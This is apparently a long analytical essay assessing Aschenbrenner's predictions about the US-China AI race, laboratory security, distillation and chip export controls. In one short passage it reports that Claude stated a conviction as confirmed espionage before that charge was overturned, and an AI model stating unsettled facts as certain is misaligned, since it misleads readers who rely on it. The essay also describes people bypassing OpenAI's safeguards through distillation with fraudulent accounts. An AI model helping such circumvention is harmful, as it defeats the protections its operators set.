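Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, granted the assumptions that make a race attractive, namely that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and act to survive. On those assumptions, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence. They saw three ways the project might avoid provoking an attack. China might not understand the stakes, but then it would not be racing. The United States might hide the project, but its power use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

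Katzke and Futerman argued that winning would be dangerous too. In their view, AI could give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when people would find it hardest to control. They also argued that whoever controlled a system that could defeat any foreign army would have the same power over fellow citizens, making a coup far more likely.

They concluded that each country would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. They illustrated this with made-up payoffs:

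| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

The paper's table fits its argument only if each cell lists the column player's payoff first. With these payoffs, a country does better on average by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

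Aschenbrenner's argument implies different entries in the table. If a country that raced alone kept control of its AI and gained lasting dominance, it might do better than under mutual restraint, and the temptation to cheat would wreck a treaty. The disagreement therefore depends on how likely the winner is to keep control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman also gave an example in which the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% risk that China will build it if the United States does not. The United States would then race because building looks safer, unless China can show that it is holding back.

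Aschenbrenner thought no such assurance would last. The arms treaties of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If both had agreed to keep none, a few secret bombs would have given one side an enormous advantage. He thought cheating on AI limits would bring a similar advantage, because a lead of only months could be decisive. But he doesn't discuss inspections in the chapter, and they could make secret work much harder.

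Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which seems optimistic. Brundage, who wants an agreement, doubted that outside signs alone would reveal how a data centre's computing power was being used. Hendrycks and colleagues rejected a voluntary moratorium because nobody could verify it, but suggested that AI inspectors might one day check a site and report only whether it complied. Rendall and colleagues warned that better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Verification therefore looks most promising while the work still needs enormous data centres. Even so, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

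### What a lead would buy

Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that the United States could slow down without being overtaken. He imagined a six-month delay during the intelligence explosion while researchers checked that they could still control their systems. That delay would reduce a two-year lead to 18 months, but it would reduce an eight-month lead to two months, which he considered no margin.

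The leader would have to know how far ahead it was and be willing to give up some of its lead. Rendall and colleagues pointed out that the Trump administration sought "global AI dominance" but had shown little concern for whether superintelligence would have the right goals. Officials who fear defeat may also accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues thought such officials might tolerate a more than 10% chance of losing control. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton had set a limit of three in a million on the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

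A lead over China would not protect an American laboratory from American competitors. Brundage noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy allowing them to relax safeguards if others did. A company two months ahead of its nearest American competitor would feel pressure to do so even if China were two years behind. The government project Aschenbrenner proposed might remove that pressure, but it would give even more power to a few people.

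### Whether talk of a race creates one

Scholars of international relations call it "securitisation" when someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to survival and persuades others to accept emergency measures. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why great powers often fail to act together against dangers to humanity, and found that they tended to put national security first. Critics of Aschenbrenner say that he encouraged this pattern by treating superintelligence chiefly as a contest that the United States had to win. Officials who believe that coming second would be ruinous will see a pause as surrender. Repeated American claims that China is already racing may then lead it to start.

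AI companies had reasons to spread the idea. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Wang attended Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later he was a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned against a bid for monopoly.

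One reply to critics of the race story is that advanced AI has military uses however people describe it, and Chinese leaders can see its progress for themselves. Fear for national security can also lead to cooperation, as it did when the United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals. The critics argue convincingly that a race story narrows the choices officials consider. It is much harder to show that American rhetoric has changed what Beijing does, since Chinese companies have commercial reasons to build better AI anyway.

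### How insiders have divided

People from the American laboratories who expect AGI soon disagree about what to do. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, published *AI 2040*, which proposed that the United States and China slow AI development together and verify compliance on both sides. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He called for common safety standards, outside audits and penalties for breaking the rules.

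Amodei had earlier put more trust in staying ahead. As Katzke and Futerman recount, he wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and hoped for an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. By September 2026 he was asking companies to "pace the frontier", with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). But he still argues for strict chip controls, so his plan for a slower pace still includes keeping China behind.

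Thompson (2026) wrote in *How China Thinks About AI* that in conversations about AI safety he often heard the argument that America must slow down, that it can't unless China does, and that China won't. He added that many people around the AI industry who defended American strategy to him this way first admitted they were not experts on China.

### Whether China's leadership "woke up"

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China was behind and had not yet tried very hard. He predicted that as AI improved and revenue soared, the Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI and make an extraordinary effort to catch up, partly by stealing American methods. He conceded that Beijing might instead stifle AI as a threat to the party, but said Washington should plan for an all-out Chinese effort. His forecast combined two predictions, that China's leaders would take AGI seriously and that they would respond by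 racing.

In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay on global AI governance, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). The essay said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. According to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

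青原 drew a different conclusion from this danger than Aschenbrenner did. 青原 argued that no country could contain the risks alone, attacked unnamed countries for repeated export controls, and proposed starting cooperation in less sensitive areas such as disaster relief and public health. The essay does not call for China to reach superintelligence first, or for anyone to slow down. The warning about human survival is one sentence in a long article, and some readers take it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. An essay on global governance is also a natural place for China to present itself as cooperative.

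Other official statements that autumn had a different emphasis. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in a September column for The Straits Times that China had dismissed American warnings of AI doom as "fearmongering" and was more worried about people using AI to tear society apart. Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a formal AI dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", though China's brief record of the meeting gave little more detail.

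Several specialists doubt that Beijing is racing to AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, described the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues found, more cautiously, that China was not obviously talking or acting in public as if it were racing. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, reported that Chinese officials were focused on getting AI into every level of the economy in forms they could monitor and steer. The introduction to an essay by Di in *China's AI Strategy* likewise contrasted the leadership's practical approach with the American pursuit of superintelligence.

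Chinese companies look more ambitious. Alibaba publicly embraced the goal of superintelligence in 2025, according to an NBC News story listed by CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025). By June 2026, Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic on self-improving AI, according to Chow's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026). The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Still, jacquesthibs had the impression that these companies had started to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

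By late 2026, Chinese companies were pursuing AGI and the authoritative party journal *Qiushi* had published an essay discussing AGI's most extreme risks, but there was no clear public sign of a state crash programme. That is only moderately reassuring, because China could keep such a programme secret, and its drive to spread AI through the economy also builds up computing power and expertise that it could redirect later. Aschenbrenner had assumed that governments worried enough to take AI safety seriously would also conclude that they had to win. The *Qiushi* essay is some evidence against that, though it shows only what the party was willing to publish.

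## The warning that laboratory secrets would leak

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to keep a lead of about two years, but in 2024 he thought its laboratories were about to give it away. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he warned that China could save years of work by stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets.

He thought model weights would matter most once AGI existed. Stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods used to train it would do little for China, but the weights of a model that could do AI research would let China start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind. He still wanted work on protecting weights to begin at once, because it would take several years and require new hardware and different cluster designs.

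He thought algorithmic secrets needed strong protection much sooner, because laboratories were already developing the methods that would lead to AGI. These included reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and synthetic data, which is training material that models write. He believed Chinese developers would be stuck at the data wall without such methods. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks. Friends had told him that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

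### The security Aschenbrenner asked for

Some improvements looked easy to him. Quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and he thought AI companies could reach the same standard by themselves. That might stop ordinary commercial spying. To withstand an all-out effort by a state, he asked for:

- data centres with no connection to outside networks and the physical security of a military base, both for training models and for running them
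- hardware encryption and close scrutiny of the whole hardware supply chain
- secure rooms of the kind that governments use for classified work, for all research staff
- security clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and limits on employees' freedom to leave
- approval from several people before anyone could run code
- strict limits on outside software and services
- continual test break-ins by the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body.

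Aschenbrenner did not think companies could protect their model weights alone. He cited a security expert's estimate that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the chance below 10%. Aschenbrenner argued that a government can order intensive vetting, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the NSA's knowledge of how states attack. He did not name the expert, and he admitted that he had no security clearance and that the government's security record was imperfect.

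Companies might object that strict security would slow them down. He replied that the country would gain a bigger lead by working at 90% of full speed in secret than by working at full speed and having everything stolen. This argument holds if rivals would otherwise get everything at once, but it is weaker if only some secrets leak or if rivals work out the same methods themselves.

### Secrets weighed against chips

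Aschenbrenner estimated that American controls on Nvidia chips raised the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold. He thought the secrets American laboratories would hold within a few years could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He put algorithmic progress at half an order of magnitude a year, or about a factor of three, so one year of American progress would offset the whole cost increase from the chip controls. Secrets worth 10 to 100 times more compute would equal two to four years of progress.

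On these figures, secrecy mattered far more than chip controls. Aschenbrenner called the controls prescient, but complained that the United States was willing to cost American investors hundreds of billions of dollars to impose a threefold handicap while leaking threefold gains "all over the place".

The ranking depends on how far ahead the American laboratories are. Aschenbrenner assumed that they would be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and he based the value of those secrets on that assumption, not on a measurement. At the rate of progress he used, a lead of two to four years equals a factor of 10 to 100. If the lead were only six months, the secrets would be worth a factor of less than two, and the chip controls would matter more.

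The threefold figure is also a difference in cost, so it applies to a laboratory that can buy as many chips as it can pay for. A laboratory that can't get enough chips at any price faces a harsher limit. Which situation Chinese laboratories face depends partly on how many chips China can make. Stolen methods also don't cancel the effect of the chip controls. Because the gains from compute and algorithms multiply, a Chinese laboratory that knew every American secret would still pay three times as much as an American one for the same result.

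### What had leaked by June 2026

Aschenbrenner warned that American laboratories would develop the key breakthroughs for AGI within 12 to 24 months and promptly leak them to the Chinese Communist Party. The 24 months ended in June 2026.

He was right about where the next advance would come from. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Chinese developers therefore had the method well before his deadline, but they could have got it through theft, querying American models, their own research or published work.

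The best-documented theft happened before Aschenbrenner wrote the essay. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 1,000 files on the company's AI supercomputing infrastructure while secretly serving as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, according to a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He pasted the files into a notes application, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A jury convicted him on 14 counts in January 2026.

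In August a federal judge upheld Ding's conviction for stealing trade secrets but acquitted him of espionage, overturning that part of his conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The evidence did not prove that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

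Neither Ding's theft nor the 2023 break-in at OpenAI involved methods that American laboratories developed after June 2024. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, nevertheless counted Aschenbrenner's warnings about states exploiting weak security as vindicated. Claude, the AI model that did most of the analysis for that review, cited Ding's conviction as confirmed espionage in a reply to a reader, five months before the judge threw out the espionage counts. Other thefts may have gone unnoticed. Google did not detect Ding's copying at first, and Aschenbrenner thought Google caught him only because he drew attention to himself, for instance by starting prominent companies in China.

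DeepSeek probably worked out much of R1's method itself, since rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't require access to an American model. Edison, a forum user who published a partly AI-written scorecard of Aschenbrenner's predictions in June 2026, cited Epoch AI's view that two features of DeepSeek's model designs were real innovations. But OpenAI had already shown with o1 that the approach worked, and it told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning.

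Aschenbrenner drew his historical case for secrecy from the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly, and the German project made the mistake of pursuing heavy water instead. Fermi's silence worked because his figures would have corrected the German error. Secrecy gives much less protection against a rival who can run the experiment properly.

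Published work gave Chinese developers much of their starting point. Aschenbrenner wrote that until a couple of years before his essay, laboratories had published nearly everything, including the basic design of language models and the rules for scaling them up. In the China chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he noted that the Chinese model Yi-34B seemed to use the architecture of Meta's freely available Llama 2 with only a few lines of code changed. The leading laboratories had stopped publishing their best methods by 2024, so open publication explains less of what China learned from the United States after that. However, DeepSeek did publish R1's method, so every other Chinese developer could read it without espionage.

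### Distillation

Since 2024, the best-documented way for Chinese developers to obtain American AI abilities has been distillation, which *Lock Down the Labs* does not mention. A developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, without access to the stronger model's weights or code. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over developers who use false accounts and break a competitor's terms of use.

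Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese laboratories had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

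Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the online version of an October 2026 report by the think tank SCSP. These are Anthropic's own counts of its competitors' activity, and SCSP treats them as allegations.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories got access to it through resellers. The House Select Committee on the CCP described one, Chatfire, that supplied more than 70 smaller resellers and handled over $1 million of use a day.

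In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Most of the American models that they said DeepSeek used to train R1 and an earlier model, V3, came out after January 2025. Those models may have helped with later versions, but DeepSeek could not have used them to train the original R1.

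China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. A spokesperson said that distillation was common practice and that American companies did it too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) quoted a US official as saying that Washington considered it the main reason China had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, which showed that the practice had spread from academic experiments into industry. In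 one early experiment, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and used them to build 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

Test scores can't settle the disagreement. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163. The American agencies said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, but SCSP cautioned that such scores can't be used to separate the effect of distillation from that of China's own engineering.

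A better test began when American companies made distillation harder. The Chinese company Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If other Chinese companies also slow down, that will be much stronger evidence than the number of exchanges. But Z.AI released a smaller model in November, and said a new design let the model match others about three times its size or larger.

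None of this publicly proves that China stole the key breakthroughs by June 2026. Extracting a model's hidden reasoning comes closest to what Aschenbrenner predicted, since it can show a competitor something about how the model works. Most distillation copies what a model can do without revealing its training method. Aschenbrenner was right that China would stay competitive, but he thought leaked algorithmic secrets were the most likely reason. The public evidence points more to distillation and Chinese research.

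### Open models against closed ones

Aschenbrenner also expected secrecy to make open models, whose weights anyone can download, fall behind. In the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that new companies and open-source projects had been able to compete while the methods were public, and that they would now have "a much harder time". In *Lock Down the Labs*, he predicted that unless their secrets leaked, a few American laboratories would be far ahead, with an advantage equivalent to 10 or 100 times as much compute.

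Open models stayed much closer than that. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them were on average three months behind the most capable models. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put their lag at four months, and noted that this probably understated the gap because companies do not always release their most capable models.

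Two other comparisons differ on whether open models have been catching up since DeepSeek's appeared. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a public index and puts the lag at 2 to 3.5 months by June 2026, down from nearly ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out. By May 2026 it was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train on questions they have never seen.

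Even ten months is far less than the two to four years that Aschenbrenner's figures imply. He assumed that better chips and algorithms together would increase effective compute tenfold a year. At that rate, a ten-month lag equals a difference of about seven times in effective compute. An algorithmic advantage of 10 to 100 times does not show up in released models.

Edison graded the prediction as clearly wrong. A reader objected that open models were still well behind and that investors clearly believed the closed laboratories had an advantage. Edison replied that if China can download a nearly equal model a few months later, locking down the laboratories delays China but doesn't deny it the ability. This reply is fair for released models, but it doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, which outsiders can neither download nor query. The Cipher Brief's *Helping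 the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* identified such internal models as the most important target for thieves, for much the same reason that Aschenbrenner worried about the weights of an automated researcher.

Edison would reconsider the verdict if the gap grew beyond 18 months for two generations of models in a row, or if distillation turned out to explain much of the open models' performance and companies found a lasting way to block it.

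### Laboratory security since 2025

In 2024 Google DeepMind rated its own security at level 0 on its scale of 0 to 4. Aschenbrenner thought the company might have the best security of any laboratory. He believed level 3 would keep out North Korea and level 4 would offer at least a chance against the most capable states.

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the consultancy Gladstone AI found that the supply chain for AI data centres was highly exposed to spying and sabotage, partly because key components come from China. Arnold (2025) cited other findings from the report in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, including that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre and that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to model weights. The finding about access is a judgement about what China can do and does not identify a particular theft.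 Gladstone's report also links to *Situational Awareness*, and Arnold called the laboratories "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", a phrase from a passage by the investor Marc Andreessen that Aschenbrenner had quoted. These warnings are therefore not all independent of Aschenbrenner's essay.

Companies have been more open about their defences against distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had built systems to spot suspicious patterns of use, tightened checks on the kinds of account that distillers most often exploited, and begun sharing technical warning signs with other laboratories. It was also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a competitor's model. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised companies to take similar measures, including subtly altering answers to suspected distillers.

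The US government has also used diplomacy and sanctions. In July 2026 Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Linwei Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*). Ding was still appealing his remaining conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

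The federal government has been slow to help the laboratories themselves. In 2025 members of both parties in Congress proposed that the NSA write a security playbook for advanced AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre where companies could share information about threats. In spring 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP was still asking Congress to authorise and fund the centre.

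These measures are much milder than the ones Aschenbrenner wanted, and companies have a commercial reason to prefer them. A data centre with no outside connection could not serve customers over the internet. A laboratory that applied his rules to its best models would prevent their distillation, but it would also have to stop selling access to them.

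## What the 2024 essay said about chips, and what China has built since

Aschenbrenner expected China to catch up partly by stealing algorithms and partly by building more than the United States. He considered the American chip controls prescient, but in the China chapter of *Situational Awareness* he warned against assuming that they had neutered China. He thought China could make good enough chips itself and build power stations faster than the United States. The chapter contains no call for tighter limits on processors, and its only complaint about the rules is a remark about memory in a footnote.

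### Why 7 nanometres seemed enough

Aschenbrenner's main example was the Ascend 910B, an AI chip designed by the Chinese company Huawei. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, manufactured it with a 7-nanometre process. Printing much finer patterns would require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which export controls keep out of China. Aschenbrenner wrote, "7nm is enough!" He reasoned that Nvidia had used 7 nanometres for its A100, and the 910B performed about as well. He attributed most of the progress in AI chips to better design, and thought China was probably already stealing Nvidia's designs from the supply chain in Taiwan.

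He was less sure how many 7-nanometre chips China could make, which he called a "critical open question", but he saw a reasonable chance of large-scale production within a few years. China could still import chips for other uses, so it could reserve all its 7-nanometre capacity for AI.

### The cost of a Chinese data centre

By Aschenbrenner's figures, a 910B cost about $17,000. Nvidia's H100 did about three times as much work as an A100 and sold for $20,000 to $25,000. If a 910B performs like an A100, a Chinese buyer would need three of them to match one H100. They would cost $51,000, or 2 to 2.6 times the price of the H100.

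In another footnote he argued that a penalty of this size would be smaller as a share of the whole data centre's cost. Manufacturing, including memory and packaging, made up less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, because Nvidia's margin was so large. Chips made up 50% to 60% of the cost of a data centre. He did not calculate the resulting increase. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $20 to make. If the manufacturing cost triples to $60 and the other $80 stays the same, the price rises by 40%, to $140. With chips at 55% of the data centre's cost, the total rises by 22%.

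Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Rise in the data centre's cost |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing cost triples; margin stays the same in dollars | 22% |
| Only the processor itself, 5% of the price, costs ten times as much to make | 25% |
| Chips cost 2 to 2.6 times as much, as the 910B's price implied | 55% to 88% |
| All manufacturing costs rise tenfold; margin stays the same in dollars | 99% |
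| Manufacturing cost triples; margin stays the same as a percentage | 110% |

Aschenbrenner wrote that China could probably "stomach" chips ten times as expensive without hugely increasing the cost of its data centres. That is right if only the processor's cost rises tenfold, but a tenfold rise in all manufacturing costs would double the cost of the data centres.

Keeping the margin the same in dollars is reasonable if Beijing cares more about getting chips than about Huawei's profits. Huawei could even sell its chip at cost, for $60, and undercut Nvidia's $100 one. But the prices Aschenbrenner quoted for 2024 were 2 to 2.6 times as high for the same performance, above the 1.4 times in his calculation. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the data centre costs the same, though he acknowledged in a third footnote that less efficient chips need more power and networking. If everything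 except the chips had to double in size, that alone would add 45%.

His estimate of the price penalty has held up fairly well. In its 2026 report on Huawei, Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The two chips can move about the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar, which matters more than arithmetic for some tasks.

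The calculation's weakness is that it covers price but leaves out how many chips China can make. When yield, the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work, is low, a factory has to throw away most of its processors. If the processor accounts for only 5% of the price, this doesn't make the finished chip much more expensive, but the factory has far fewer chips to sell.

### The memory footnote

AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Aschenbrenner noted that China still used Western memory of this kind, "which for some reason is not export controlled?" He added that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was expected to send out samples the following year.

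In December 2024, six months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, the United States introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory. The subject and timing fit his complaint, but they don't show that officials got the idea from him, since anyone who took apart a Chinese AI chip could see that it relied on foreign memory. Showing a link would require a document or testimony from someone who worked on the rule.

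The controls came late enough for Chinese companies to prepare. Epoch AI estimated that they stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory in the last months of 2024.

### What Huawei has been able to make

Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce about 1.5 million in 2026, according to Epoch AI's central estimates. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips in 2026. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Epoch AI converted both 2026 totals into H100 equivalents, which came to 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output by this measure is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of the estimate.

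Foreign parts made much of this output possible. Huawei used a front company to get around the controls and buy processors from TSMC in Taiwan. In *Fab Whack a Mole*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis at first considered such purchases small compared with SMIC's own production. It later put the total at more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. According to its *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei relied on this stock through 2024 and 2025.

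By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 600,000 910B chips, which contain one die each, and 907,000 910C chips, which contain two. Together they needed about 2.4 million working dies. SMIC made some of them, but TSMC's dies could have covered most of the total, even after losses in packaging. Huawei's early sales are therefore weak evidence that China could mass-produce 7-nanometre AI chips.

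SMIC has since increased its capacity, and SemiAnalysis forecast that it would stop being the main limit on Ascend production. Yields are still a problem, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gave the example of a process in which 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei cut the dies in its 2026 chips from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably for this reason. At the defect density in the example, that would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%, though SMIC's actual yields may differ.

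Memory has become the tightest limit on chip production. Half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use a slower kind that China can make in quantity. Another 430,000 use stockpiled foreign memory and memory smuggled in during 2025. Only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the remaining 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. Epoch AI considered its smuggling figures highly speculative, but expected the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

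CXMT's progress has been slower than readers might have expected from Aschenbrenner's footnote. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume. But Epoch AI cited SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's wafer starts for this memory would rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028.

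Huawei tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its current system links 384 chips, and the next is meant to link 8,192, while Nvidia links 72 in a rack. In the largest Huawei systems, data traveling between distant chips shares connections and may be delayed. Software is another difficulty. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

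Other developers may have done better. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats this claim as unverified. If Meituan is right, Chinese chips can already train very large models, and China mainly lacks enough chips rather than the skill to use them.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

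Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips that American rules were meant to keep from them. Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Remote use, which means renting chips in a data centre abroad, was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China.

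Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and may also have smuggled chips into China. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them when it audited Megaspeed in late 2025, but later said it had located "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

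Other cases suggest that smuggling is widespread, though many have yet to reach a verdict. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok company in that case reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Grunewald pointed out that all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts.

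Trade records also suggest smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce this $3.2 billion gap, but the gap doesn't prove that the servers contained banned chips.

The computing capacity China rents abroad may now be as important as Huawei's entire output. In October 2026 the Russian technology site ServerNews relayed a South China Morning Post report that put China's remote access to foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2027 forecast may already be out of date. According to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), the Commerce Department issued a rule on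 remote access in November.

Some developers also bought chips before any controls existed. High-Flyer, the trading firm behind DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, according to Financial Times reporting cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

### China's share of the world's compute

China has a much smaller share of the world's AI compute than the United States, but the figure depends on whether one counts by where the computers are or by who owns the chips. By location, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in May 2025 and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen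 over time.

The 5% figure counts chips that Chinese companies own, so it excludes those they rent abroad. If it also excludes smuggled chips, and if Grunewald is right that rented and smuggled chips supply almost half of China's compute, Chinese companies could use nearly 10% of the world total.

### Electricity

Aschenbrenner thought power would limit the largest AI clusters more than chips would. He expected a trillion-dollar cluster to need 100 gigawatts, and noted that in a decade China had built roughly as much generating capacity as the United States' total capacity.

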